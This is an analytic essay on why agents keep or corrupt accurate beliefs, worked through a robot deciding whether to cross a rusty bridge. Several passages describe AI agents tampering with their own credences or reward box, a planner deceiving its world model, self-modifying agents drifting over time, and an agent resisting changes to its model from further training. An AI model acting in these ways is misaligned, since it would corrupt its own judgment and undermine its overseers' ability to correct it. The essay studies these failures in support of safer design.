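This raises the worry that the agent will also tamper with its belief. Everitt and Hutter compare this temptation to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a 1974 thought experiment that they describe as offering the option to believe that the world is perfect.

They argue that none of the agents in their paper would be tempted to tamper with their own beliefs. An agent chooses each action using its present beliefs about the future, and the action can change only its later beliefs. If its model is accurate, it predicts that gathering diamonds will put more of them in the goal area than tampering will, so it gathers diamonds. It might still want a false belief for some other reason, such as the belief's effect on other agents, but not merely because it would later believe it had more diamonds.

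A designer can easily build an agent that would tamper. Everitt and Hutter explain that the designer would have it predict its own future mental states instead of future states of the world, and assign reward based on what those mental states represent. Such an agent would prefer a future in which it believes there are a hundred diamonds to one in which there are actually ten.

Everitt and Hutter give a second argument using causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decisions, its reward and everything in between as points joined by arrows from cause to effect. An agent can have a reason to control some quantity for its own sake only if arrows lead from its action through that quantity to its reward without passing through its later decisions. Its memory affects its reward only through those decisions. The agent therefore has no reason to forget an unwelcome fact, and it does best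 to keep its memory as informative as possible. The argument covers many but not all kinds of belief tampering, because they use memory in the diagram as a stand-in for belief. The diagram already represents what the agent believes, so including belief fully would have required putting the diagram inside itself.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the same remedy for wireheading, which they credit to Daniel Dewey. Suppose a box inside the agent issues its rewards. An agent that tries to get high outputs from the box will try to take control of it, but an agent that uses the current box to score the predicted outcomes of its plans will not, because the unaltered box scores the plan to alter it.

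This doesn't fully settle the matter, since agents that plan with a learned model often exploit its errors, choosing plans that the model predicts will earn a high reward but that fail in the real environment. Everitt and Hutter reply that their claim is about the whole agent, planner and world model together. To the planner alone, the world model is part of the environment, and the planner may well gain by fooling it. Demski and Garrabrant have a similar concern about an agent made of an epistemic subsystem, which aims for accurate beliefs, and an instrumental subsystem, which uses those beliefs to track its own success. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable than the epistemic one, it may try to fool it. They admit that real agents are unlikely to divide so neatly. Everitt and Hutter think this failure may be less dangerous than other kinds of tampering because it usually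 makes the agent ineffective, though an ineffective agent can still have accidents.

So an agent with no reason to deceive itself may still contain a part that has a reason to deceive it. The argument from present beliefs is a good reason to expect a well-designed planner to refuse a harmful edit, but the planner may still need a barrier between itself and the world model.

A revised version of the paper describes a difficulty with making reward depend on belief. The reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, but the way the agent encodes them may change. Suppose the numbers (0.9, 0.1) mean "the bridge will probably hold" today and "the bridge will probably fail" after the agent's model has changed. An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this may try to prevent changes to its world model, including those from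 further training. An agent that plans as if its model will stay the same has no such motive, but also does nothing to protect the model.

### The robot edits its credence

Suppose the robot at the bridge can overwrite its credence of 0.6 with 0.99. Crossing would then appear to be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4 instead of −14, so the robot would cross.

| Credence used to judge the edit | Edit, then cross | No edit, take the road |
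|---|---|---|
| Edited (0.99) | 9.4 | 4 |
| Present (0.6) | −14 | 4 |

A robot that judges the edit by the beliefs it would have afterwards accepts it, because 9.4 is more than 4. A robot that judges by its present beliefs refuses, because it predicts that the edit would make it confident enough to drive onto a bridge with a 40 per cent chance of failing.

The robot that uses its edited beliefs would gain nothing by editing its credence to 0.8, because crossing would still look worse than the road. Above 0.9, the apparent value of crossing keeps rising with the credence, so the most attractive edit is to a credence of exactly 1, which makes crossing look worth 10.

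Suppose an engineer offers the robot a perfect inspection of the bridge, which costs 1, before it chooses a route. If the robot has a credence of 0.6 that the bridge is sound, it expects the inspection to find it sound 60 per cent of the time. The robot would cross if the bridge is sound and take the road if it isn't, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. This is 3.6 more than it expects without the inspection, so it should pay for the inspection, which leaves it with 6.6 on average.

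After the edit, the same calculation gives 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 4 = 9.94. This is only 0.54 more than the 9.4 the robot already expects from crossing. Inspecting lowers the payoff by 1, so the robot no longer has a reason to look for the mistake and skips the inspection.

A smaller edit would not have stopped the robot from checking the bridge. At a credence of 0.95, the inspection appears to be worth 2.7, so the robot would pay for it and find out whether the bridge was sound. Above a credence of about 0.98, the robot is too confident to think the inspection is worth its price.

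More evidence could still correct the robot, but slowly. Suppose it notices other warning signs, independent of one another and, like the rust, twice as common on bridges that fail as on bridges that hold. Each sign halves the odds that the bridge will hold. Starting from odds of 99 to 1, the robot needs four signs before its credence falls below 0.9 and it turns back. If it had written 1 instead of 0.99, no number of signs would be enough, because it would give failure a probability of zero, which Bayesian updating can't raise.

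### Agents that choose imperfectly

The robot's refusal depends on it choosing exactly the best option. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examine what happens to the 2016 results if the agent is slightly less than perfectly rational in one of four ways. It may make slightly suboptimal choices, or it may choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, belief or discount factor.

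Suboptimal choice is the dangerous one. Tětek and colleagues define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choices are worth at most ε less than the best available, counting all their discounted consequences. If such an agent can modify itself, the value it stands to lose from step t onwards, averaged over possible histories, can be as large as

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The second term is the most that any agent can lose. The first term grows exponentially with time because a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ when discounted to step 1. The agent's accuracy at the start guarantees that this discounted loss is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε / γ^(t−1).

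Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact by constructing an agent that keeps replacing its policy. For example, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, suppose the agent has two actions, worth 1 and 0. It takes the better action for 66 steps, switching to a new policy each time, then takes the worthless action forever. At step 1, the value of this plan is less than 0.01 below the optimum, so the agent may accept it, even though from step 67 onwards it loses all the value still available.

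The other errors don't build up in this way. For a perfect optimizer with the same discount factor, the bounds compare as follows:

| Error of size 0.01 (γ = 0.9) | Upper bound on the loss, out of a possible 10 |
|---|---|
| Suboptimal choice | 0.01 at step 1, about 1 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | 0.2 at any step |
| Wrong belief | 1.65 at any step |

An agent with a wrong utility function loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in the utility of any step. An agent with a wrong belief loses at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), where ε is the largest error in the probability of any set of next observations. An agent that discounts the future too steeply also has a limit on its losses that does not rise with time. All three limits are the same whether or not the agent can modify itself. An agent that optimizes perfectly will reject any change that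 looks worse by its nearly correct knowledge, so its errors stay the same size.

With ε set to zero, the analysis gives a shorter proof of the 2016 theorem on realistic agents. It also corrects the theorem, which was originally stated to hold in every possible case but holds only with probability 1.

Tětek and colleagues keep the assumption that belief is independent of self-modification. The figure of 1.65 therefore limits only the harm from errors already in the agent's belief, not from errors the agent introduces itself. A belief edit fits their analysis better as a change of policy, in which case the exponential bound applies.

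Suppose the robot discounts by 0.9 per delivery and its choices can fall short of the best by up to 0.1. In 50 deliveries it will reach another bridge like this one, with no inspection available. If it edits its credence for that bridge to 0.99, it will lose 18 when it gets there, but today that loss counts as only 18 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.09. This is less than 0.1, so the robot may make the edit, and when it reaches the river it will see nothing wrong with crossing.

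How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If later deliveries are worth less, the robot has lost almost nothing by its own standards. If its designers added the discount only to make planning manageable and care about the fiftieth delivery as much as the first, they have lost the full 18. Steeper discounting makes the problem worse. With γ at 0.5, the possible loss doubles at every step.

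All these figures are worst cases for agents that can modify themselves without limit and without outside correction. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every slightly imperfect agent will decay like this. They suggest studying whether an agent that knew about its own imperfection would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, that knowledge would not necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its own errors can contain the same errors.

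## When accurate beliefs serve an agent's goals, and when they do not

The robot at the bridge refused to overwrite its credence because the edit would have sent it across on cables it had reason to doubt. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved the more general result that an ideal agent never expects to do worse by having free information. Even an agent that cares only about delivering parcels therefore has a reason to want accurate beliefs. But the proof relies on several assumptions, and when one of them fails, an agent may do better with less information or with a false belief.

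### Good's theorem

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle Good was answering, which came from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer imagined betting on a horse called Eclipse. One probability that Eclipse will win is based only on the fact that the champion jockey is riding, and another is based on many further facts as well. If a probability is just a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both figures are correct, so it is unclear why a gambler should prefer the second. Good answered that the gambler can expect to make better choices with it. Torsell shows that Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related answer in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey had left a version in an unpublished note.

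Suppose an agent can either choose an act now or make a free observation first. If it observes, it will update on the result by Bayes' theorem and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. By Good's theorem, observing first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now, and a higher one unless the same act would be best whatever the result.

For the proof, take each possible result E_k and each act A_j, and work out how much that combination contributes to expected utility:

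g(k, j) = Σ P(H_i) × P(E_k | H_i) × U(A_j, H_i)

The sum is over the hypotheses H_i, which for the robot are that the bridge will hold and that it will fail. An agent that chooses now has to take the same act whatever the result would have been, so it adds up g over the results for each act and picks the act with the largest total. An agent that observes first can pick the act with the largest g for each result. The second method can't do worse, because the agent could still pick the same act for every result.

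Here are the contributions for the perfect inspection that the engineer offered the robot, now free of charge:

| Result of inspection | Cross | Take the road | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (probability 0.6) | 6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Unsound (probability 0.4) | −20 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Total | −14 | 4 | 7.6 |

The inspection therefore raises the robot's expected utility from 4 to 7.6.

The observation doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a free test passes 90 per cent of sound bridges and 10 per cent of unsound ones. The robot would cross after a pass and take the road after a fail, which is worth 5.08 on average, still better than 4. In 4 per cent of cases, though, the test would pass an unsound bridge and the robot would end up in the river. The theorem concerns what the agent expects given its present credences, so it doesn't rule out bad luck or protect an agent whose credences were already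 badly wrong.

Some observations have no value, such as the robot's look at the cables. Even clean cables would have raised the robot's credence only to 0.9, where the two routes are equally good, so the road was a best choice whatever the camera showed.

Good also applied his theorem to evidence that an agent already has. He treated stored evidence as a record that the agent consults, and each consultation as another observation. A robot that is free to use its whole memory or ignore part of it should therefore use all of it.

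### Learning and tampering

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* extends Good's theorem to cases where an agent becomes more confident without becoming certain, and to cases where it changes its beliefs just by thinking, without observing anything new. The agent needs to trust the coming change, meaning that if it supposes its later credence in a claim will be x, its present credence in the claim, on that supposition, is also x.

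The average of the agent's possible later credences therefore equals its present credence. For instance, a perfect inspection will move the robot's credence to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, which averages 0.6. If p is the robot's credence, its best option is worth 4 when p is at most 0.9 and 60p − 50 above that. Because the graph of this value against p never bends downwards, spreading the credence out around the same average can raise the expected value but can't lower it.

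Overwriting a credence of 0.6 with 0.99 fails Skyrms's condition. If the robot supposes that it will make the edit, it still thinks the bridge has only a 0.6 chance of holding. An agent can therefore use the condition to tell learning from tampering, based on its present beliefs. It can't detect every fault this way, since it may trust a broken camera.

### What the proof takes for granted

Skyrms sets out the theorem's assumptions and gives cases where they fail. One assumption is that observing something does not change it. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago, but lighting it used it up. Similarly, a robot that tested an old bridge by driving a heavy lorry over it might weaken the bridge.

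The agent must also be certain that it will respond well to what it learns. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a mindworm to make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. He also imagines a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. After a perfect inspection, a robot with either problem would take the road when the bridge was sound and cross when it wasn't, for an average of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 50 = −17.6. It would do better to refuse the inspection and take the road. An agent that expects something to corrupt its reasoning may therefore no longer have a reason to gather evidence.

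The theorem also depends on how the agent calculates expected utility. It fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good an outcome the agent would expect on learning that it had performed the act. Skyrms shows this with a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a psychological test predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Suppose the test is right 90 per cent of the time. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box and expects $900,000.

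If the experimenter offers a free look inside the opaque box, the agent refuses. Whatever it saw, it would then take both boxes, because only the extra $1,000 would still depend on its choice. Accepting the offer is therefore evidence that the test predicted two boxes, and the agent expects only $101,000 if it looks.

### When a belief does more than guide a choice

In Good's setting, an agent's credences affect what happens only through its choices. Everitt and Hutter's argument that an agent has no reason to forget unwelcome facts relies on a similar condition. The condition fails if the agent has feelings about its beliefs, if others can read those beliefs, or if holding a belief helps make it true.

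In 1982, the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens studied feelings about beliefs using a model of workers in dangerous industries. According to a commentary from the Foundation for Economic Education, higher wages in the model draw people into hazardous jobs, and cognitive dissonance then leads them to believe the jobs are safe, so they don't buy the safety equipment on offer.

Yang (2025), in *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, gives the example of a worker who thinks a chemical at a plant is equally likely to be safe or poisonous. Working there is worth 2 if it is safe and −4 if it is poisonous, so −1 on average. During a downturn the alternative is worth −4, so he takes the job. When the economy recovers, the alternative is worth 0 and he ought to leave. But by then he has been handling the chemical and is afraid of it. He can reduce the fear by lowering his credence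 that it is poisonous, and once that credence falls below a third, staying looks better than leaving, even though he has learned nothing new about the chemical. He would have bound himself in advance to leave if he could.

In Yang's model, the worker weighs the comfort of thinking well of his past choice against a cost of moving away from his original belief. Dissonance can make poor information less valuable to him, because such information can stir up his doubts without settling them. It can also make good information more valuable, because good information can remove the uncertainty that troubled him.

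An agent whose beliefs affect how it feels won't necessarily avoid evidence. Suppose a commuter has to cross a bridge whatever she learns about it, and her credence that it will fail is 0.4. If her dread is proportional to that credence, an inspection she trusts won't change her expected dread, because it won't change her expected credence. If she is calm up to a credence of 0.5 and panics above it, she is better off without the inspection, which has a 40 per cent chance of making her panic. In the first case, she has no reason to avoid the inspection, but she would still feel better if she could edit her belief so that she thought the bridge was sound.

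An agent may also have a motive to hold inaccurate beliefs when others can read them. Heilmann (1997), in *Self-deceived about self-deception*, suggests that evolution favoured self-deception where ignorance was an advantage, as it may be when making a good impression. For example, overconfident doctors have more satisfied patients. By contrast, he argues, believing that one can jump off a cliff and fly is unlikely to help anyone survive.

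The robot could benefit in a similar way when bargaining. Suppose that someone owns the road and can read the robot's credence, and that staying at home is worth 0. At a credence of 0.6, crossing the bridge looks much worse than staying at home, so the owner can charge a toll of almost 4 and leave the robot with almost nothing. At 0.89, crossing looks worth 3.4, so the owner can charge only about 0.6, and the robot takes the road and keeps about 3.4. The false belief helps only because the robot doesn't cross the bridge. At 0.91, it would cross even if the road were free.

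Believing something can help make it true. Irving Kirsch, in a commentary in the same journal issue as Heilmann's, discusses 134 people who seemed unable to bend an arm after a hypnotic suggestion that it was rigid. About a third of them said afterwards that they could not have bent it even if they had really wanted to. Kirsch doubts that they were deceiving themselves, because the belief that they couldn't bend the arm may have been what stopped them.

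Suppose the bridge is dangerous because it is narrow, not because of its cables. A robot that doubts it can cross will brake and swerve, and it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A confident robot drives steadily and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. A credence of either 0.6 or 0.95 is therefore accurate for a robot that holds it. A robot with the lower credence takes the road and earns 4, while one with the higher credence crosses and expects to earn 7. The robot has a good practical reason to prefer the higher credence, and adopting it would not make the robot believe anything false. A credence of 0.99 would still be too high, because even a confident robot succeeds only 95 per cent of the time.

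### A future self with other preferences

Even when a belief affects the outcome only through an agent's choices, the agent may do better to leave the belief inaccurate if it will want something different by the time it chooses. Bénabou and Tirole develop this case in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002) for people who give extra weight to the present.

Suppose a task takes effort that a person counts as a loss of 2, and success brings a gain of 10 a day later. Suppose also that she halves the value of everything that is not immediate. On the day of the task, the loss counts in full but the gain counts as 5, so she works only if her chance of success is above 0.4. The day before, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so she halves both and wants to work the next day if the chance is above 0.2.

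Suppose that her chance of success depends on her ability, and is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. If she doesn't find out which, she acts on the average, 0.5, and works. Judged from the day before, without the halving, this is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If she does find out, she works only when the chance is 0.7, which is worth 0.5 × (7 − 2) = 2.5 on average. The free information lowers the expected value by 0.5 because it leads her to give up when the chance is 0.3, even though the day before she wanted to work in that case too.

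If the chance is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, not knowing is still worth 3, but finding out is worth 0.5 × (9 − 2) = 3.5, because she avoids wasting effort on a task at which she will probably fail. Bénabou and Tirole's model balances these two effects. Without the extra weight on the present, the first effect disappears and information can't hurt her, as in Good's theorem.

If someone doubts herself so much that she won't work, news about her ability can only help, because she has no motivation to lose. But Bénabou and Tirole prove that, among people confident enough to work, if one person would rather not know her ability, so would anyone who starts out more confident. Some may even accept a worse outcome to stay ignorant. For example, a student who drinks before an exam makes her result less informative about her ability.

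Avoiding news is easier than suppressing it. In a second part of the model, people can make themselves less likely to remember bad news, but they know they do this and allow for it, so they find good news less credible. Suppose an inspector sends the robot a warning whenever a bridge is unsound and otherwise sends nothing. A robot that keeps every warning can be sure the bridge is sound if it finds none. A robot that deletes every warning learns nothing from an empty inbox, so its credence stays at 0.6 and it takes the road even when the bridge is sound. If the robot deletes more than one warning in six, and knows this about itself, an empty inbox can never raise its credence to 0.9.

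### Talbott's coherent self-deceiver

Philosophers have often explained self-deception by dividing the mind into a part that deceives and a part that believes the deception. They do this because a person who knows that she is trying to mislead herself seems bound to fail (*Self-Deception*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). Talbott (1995), in *Intentional self-deception in a single coherent self*, argued that an undivided agent can have good reason to bias its own thinking.

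In *Does self-deception involve intentional biasing?*, Talbott (1997) describes an agent that wants to believe a claim regardless of whether it is true. He defines this desire by how the agent ranks four outcomes. The agent prefers both outcomes in which it believes the claim to both in which it doesn't, whether the claim is true or false. An agent that wants an accurate belief prefers to believe the claim if it is true and not to believe it if it is false.

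The robot at the bridge fits the second description. An invented novelist, who would rather think her book is good even if it is bad, fits the first:

| Outcome | Robot: "the bridge will hold" | Novelist: "my book is good" |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it, and it is true | 10 | 10 |
| Believes it, and it is false | −50 | 6 |
| Doesn't believe it, and it is false | 4 | 2 |
| Doesn't believe it, and it is true | 4 | 3 |

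Suppose the novelist gives the book a 0.6 chance of being good. Believing in it then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, and not believing in it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6. If reading her reviews in a biased way would raise the chance that she ends up believing in the book from 0.5 to 0.8, her overall expected utility would rise from 5.5 to 7.24. This calculation is coherent, though Talbott says it needs some further assumptions that he regards as usually uncontroversial. One natural requirement is that the bias should not do more harm elsewhere than it does good here, for instance by leading her to give up her job.

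The argument would also work with a weaker ranking, as long as the bias doesn't affect whether the claim is true. Believing only has to be better than not believing both when the claim is true and when it is false. The frightened commuter meets this condition, although she would much rather be afraid on a sound bridge than calm on a collapsing one.

Whether people bias themselves intentionally is a separate question. Talbott thinks they do, but by "intentionally" he means only that the behaviour responds to a person's desires and reasoning, which need not be conscious. His main evidence is how resourcefully self-deceivers avoid concluding that they believe something because they want to. The philosopher Alfred Mele holds that a desire can bias how someone treats the evidence without the person intending it. Talbott conceded that a decisive experiment was still a long way off. But his calculation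 doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns what a rational agent would have reason to do. The calculation implies that good reasoning alone will not stop an agent with the wrong preferences from deceiving itself.

### One agent or two

Demski raised a different problem for the protected belief layer in his essay on credit assignment. An agent with such a layer looks at the world and asks "how can I maximize utility?", then looks at its beliefs and asks "how can I maximize accuracy?" This sounded to Demski like two agents with different goals. He suspected that such a system could not "tile", meaning that it would not choose to build successors designed like itself. If the part that pursues utility ever gained control, it would remove the barrier protecting the beliefs and lose the accurate feedback that had allowed it to act effectively.

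Byrnes offers himself as a counterexample. He would enjoy having access to AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, and would not mind that it aims to win at chess rather than to achieve world peace. In *Reward Is Not Enough* he adds that if he could rewrite his own brain, he would not retrain his senses to pursue the same reward as the rest of him, because he wants to see the world accurately. He regards his epistemic system, like a pocket calculator, as a tool that is useful without sharing his goals.

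Good's theorem supports this reply. The robot needs accurate beliefs to get its parcels across the river, so asking about accuracy doesn't conflict with asking about utility. But this support holds only where the theorem applies, and Yang's worker and Talbott's self-deceiver would each have a reason to tamper with the calculator. Byrnes limits his claim to tools that are not themselves powerful agents. If AlphaZero could pursue goals without limit, he would want it to share his goals. He also accepts that the parts of a divided agent may try to trick or hack one another.

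Another reply, from a commenter on Demski's essay, was that a predictor need not be an agent. An ordinary sequence predictor follows a fixed procedure that happens to make it more accurate, without searching through possible beliefs for the ones that would maximise its accuracy.

Demski agreed that he had overdramatised the conflict and restated the point. His revised picture has one agent instead of two, and it sits on top of machinery that is not an agent. The machinery adjusts step by step to predict more accurately, without planning ahead. A barrier must still keep the agent from freely controlling this machinery, because the agent could otherwise corrupt the process by which it learns to act. Demski also thought that highly capable agents would need to choose among ways of reasoning as they choose among actions, which a complete barrier would prevent. He suggested that people may manage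 with a messy compromise, in which their goals bias their beliefs but can't fully determine them.

### The Fraught Valley

An agent that would want accurate beliefs on reflection must still survive long enough to reflect. Byrnes uses the name "Fraught Valley" for a dangerous stage in training an advanced AI system, when the system can corrupt its own beliefs but does not yet see why it shouldn't. Before this stage, the part of the system that makes plans is too limited to interfere with the other parts. After it, if training goes well, the system understands why its designers built it as they did and wants to stay that way. A robot would be in the valley if it had discovered how to overwrite its credence but still judged edits by the beliefs it would have afterwards.

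Byrnes wants to narrow the valley from both sides. First, designers can put obstacles in the way of tampering. He doesn't expect these to stop a superintelligent system, but they only have to delay the planner until it understands more. Second, designers can try to instil good motives earlier, perhaps by controlling the order in which the system learns things, so that it learns about itself late. This is difficult in a system that learns its world model from scratch, because good motives refer to things such as people and objective reality, and the system has no concepts of these at first. Byrnes thinks success is possible but calls the task "a terrifying awful mess".

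Demski suggested another safeguard, which is to let the epistemic system see what the planner intends so that it can allow for the planner's attempts to mislead it. For example, a robot that knows it inspected only the sounder end of the bridge can discount the good report. This works only if the planner cannot directly alter the hardware or the inputs.

The far side of the valley is also less secure than Byrnes's description suggests. An agent that fully understands its own design will want to keep its beliefs accurate only if accuracy serves its goals. An agent that satisfied Talbott's condition might understand the barrier perfectly and still want to remove it.

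### When several predictions would come true

Prediction still involves some practical choices when the planner is kept separate from the predictor. In a later exchange with Byrnes, Demski argued that beliefs resemble decisions in one respect, because they can change the world if anyone looks at them.

Suppose a town council reads a robot's forecast of whether a bridge will have to close within ten years. If the forecast is above 0.5, the council stops paying for repairs, and the chance of closure becomes 0.9. Otherwise the council keeps up the repairs, and the chance is 0.1. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 would both be accurate, and both have an expected squared error of 0.09, so a rule that rewards only accuracy gives the robot no reason to prefer the forecast that would probably keep the bridge open.

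A predictor could be designed to ignore the effects of its own forecasts. Demski thought this would be relatively safe because the predictor would never try to make the world fit its predictions. But if many people trusted it, it could accidentally make harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. He concluded that even purely predictive systems make some important practical decisions and should take some responsibility for them. He wanted these systems to tell users when several different forecasts would each come true if announced, and to leave the important choices to people.

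Byrnes agreed that something should select among such forecasts. He thought preferences could do this without conflicting with accuracy, because the learning rule doesn't push towards one accurate forecast over another. Pushing a belief away from the evidence is different, he warned, because the learning rule keeps pushing it back. The robot therefore loses no accuracy if it forecasts 0.1 because it wants the bridge to stay open. It can't do the same with its credence about the rusty cables, because believing they are strong doesn't make them stronger.

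## How planning can produce wishful thinking

A robot has nothing to gain from believing that rusty cables are strong, but it may come to believe this as a side effect of planning. This can happen when the robot plans by assuming that it has succeeded and then working out what must have happened along the way.

### Planning backwards from success

People often plan backward from a goal. Someone who has to be at an airport by noon may picture arriving on time and work back to when the taxi should come. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) explains a mathematical version of this, which treats choosing an action as an inference problem so that engineers can solve it with existing inference methods.

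The planner starts with a world model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. This model contains no goals, so the method adds a variable O to every step. O is 1 if the step was "optimal" and 0 if it wasn't, and its probability depends on the reward:

P(O = 1 | state, action) = exp(reward)

A probability can't be greater than 1, so the planner first subtracts the largest possible reward from all the rewards, which leaves none above zero. It then pretends to have observed that O was 1 at every step, and updates by Bayes' theorem. For a trajectory τ, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, the result is

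P(τ | success) ∝ P(τ) × exp(total reward of τ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This works well in a maze, where each move has only one possible result. All the possible routes start out equally probable, so the route with the highest reward ends up as the most probable one, and the planner can read off its actions.

If the robot takes the bridge, it either crosses safely or falls into the river. Suppose it starts by giving the bridge and the road a probability of 0.5 each. Subtracting 10 from the utilities makes them 0 for crossing safely, −60 for falling into the river and −6 for taking the road.

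| What happens | Probability beforehand | Probability of "success" | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot crosses, bridge holds | 0.3 | 1 | 0.996 |
| Robot crosses, bridge fails | 0.2 | about 10⁻²⁶ | almost 0 |
| Robot takes the road | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.004 |

The planner now crosses 99.6 per cent of the time. The assumption of success has made crossing more likely, but it has also changed what is inferred about how the world works. The probability that the bridge holds if the robot crosses has gone from 0.6 to almost exactly 1.

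This inference is sound. If a friend tells you that a parcel arrived early over the bridge, you should conclude that the bridge held. The mistake is to use that conclusion as a forecast for a robot that hasn't set out yet.

For plans with several steps, Levine calculates the value of each action by working back from the end:

Q(action) = reward + ln E[exp(V(next state))]

V is the value of the next state, calculated in the same way. The exponential lets one very good outcome dominate the average even if disaster is likely. For the bridge, the formula gives ln(0.6 × e¹⁰ + 0.4 × e⁻⁵⁰), which is about 9.5, although crossing is really worth −14. The 40 per cent chance of ending up in the river lowers the calculated value by only half a point. The robot would prefer the bridge to the road if the bridge had more than a 0.25 per cent chance of holding. It would even prefer a route over ten such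 bridges, although its chance of crossing them all is 0.6 per cent.

Levine attributes this to a mistaken assumption about control. The planner behaves as if it could choose its actions and also influence how the world responds to them (the dynamics), with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. An agent with even a little of this influence would use it to remove unlikely disasters from its risky plans.

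### Letting only the actions change

Levine's remedy is to freeze the dynamics. The planner looks for the closest match to the distribution it got by assuming success, but it may change only the probabilities of its own actions. The value of an action then depends on an ordinary average:

Q(action) = reward + E[V(next state)]

Crossing is worth −14 again and the road is worth 4. The planner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), so it crosses about once in 66 million deliveries.

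Levine shows that this is a case of structured variational inference, a standard method for approximating one distribution with a simpler one. The approximation gives the sensible answer and exact inference gives the wishful one, so a designer can't fix the problem by making the inference more accurate.

The freeze creates a small protected belief layer inside the planner. Assuming success can change P(action) but not P(outcome | action). The robot's goals still affect some of its predictions, as they should. If it has chosen the road because it wants to stay dry, it should predict a longer trip and charge its battery. Predictions about its own actions are an exception to the rule that goals shouldn't shape beliefs, because the robot makes those predictions true by acting.

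Freezing a world model doesn't make it accurate. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) points out that reinforcement learning means learning to control an unknown system, and identifies a shortcoming in Levine's framing. It proposes fixing this with K-learning, a method that addresses the statistical problem of finding out how the system behaves.

### Choosing a belief at a price

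Economists arrived at the same mathematics by starting from the pleasure of looking forward to things. *Wishful Thinking* (Caplin and Leahy, 2019) assumes that people's present well-being depends partly on what they expect, which gives them a reason to expect good outcomes. Beliefs that stray far from the evidence are harder to maintain, so the model penalizes them.

Let p(s) be the probability that the evidence gives to state s, and q(s) the probability that the agent chooses to believe. For an action a, the agent picks q to maximise

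Σ q(s) × u(a, s) − θ × Σ q(s) × ln( q(s) / p(s) )

The first sum is the expected utility according to the chosen belief. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is zero when the two are the same and grows as they move apart. The number θ is the price of each unit of divergence. (Caplin and Leahy's own θ is the reciprocal of this one.)

To find the best q, suppose the agent shifts a little probability from one state to another. At the maximum, no such shift can help, so u(a, s) − θ × ln( q(s) / p(s) ) must be the same for every state. Rearranging gives

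q(s) = p(s) × exp( u(a, s) / θ ) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(s) × exp( u(a, s) / θ ) over all states, which makes the probabilities add to 1. Putting this q back into the first expression shows that the action is worth θ × ln Z after the cost. With θ at 1, this is the value that Levine's unfrozen planner gives to crossing, about 9.5.

At higher prices the robot is less reckless:

| If the robot crosses | θ = 20 | θ = 10 |
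|---|---|---|
| Chosen credence that the bridge holds | 0.97 | 0.998 |
| Apparent expected utility | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Cost of the distortion | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| Value after the cost | 0.44 | 4.9 |

The road is worth 4, so the robot crosses the bridge when θ is 10 and takes the road when θ is 20. It switches at a θ of about 11.8. On the road, its payoff doesn't depend on the bridge, so it has no reason to distort its credence, which stays at 0.6. The robot's belief about the cables therefore depends on its route, even though the evidence is the same.

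At a θ of 20, the robot avoids the river only because it takes the cost into account. If the planner passed on the credence of 0.97 as an ordinary forecast, crossing would look worth 8.1, and the robot would cross.

The formula treats a payoff as if it were evidence. *Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2011) builds a model of wishful thinking on this idea. One parameter in the model sets how much the payoff counts as evidence and whether it makes the person optimistic or pessimistic. When θ is 20, the 60-point difference between a safe crossing and a fall multiplies the odds that the bridge holds by e³, or about 20. Each warning sign like the rust only halves those odds, so the robot's wish to get across outweighs four of them.

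Caplin and Leahy note some limits to wishful thinking. A state with zero probability stays at zero, however pleasant it would be, and an agent can be only slightly too optimistic about something that is already nearly certain. Wishful thinking can distort beliefs most when the evidence is inconclusive.

They also use the model to explain procrastination. Suppose a task carries a penalty of 1 if a person does it today. If she waits, the penalty will be 0.5 if she is free tomorrow, but 2 if she is busy and has to do it the day after. If she is equally likely to be free or busy, the average penalty for waiting is 1.25, so she should act today. With θ at 1, she comes to believe that she has an 82 per cent chance of being free, and the average penalty for waiting appears to be 0.77. Adding the penalty for distorting her belief brings the total to 0.99, which is still less than 1, so she puts the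 task off.

Caplin and Leahy show that their agent, who fools herself, chooses exactly as an agent with accurate beliefs and a greater taste for risk would. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to know what the agent believes as well as what she chooses.

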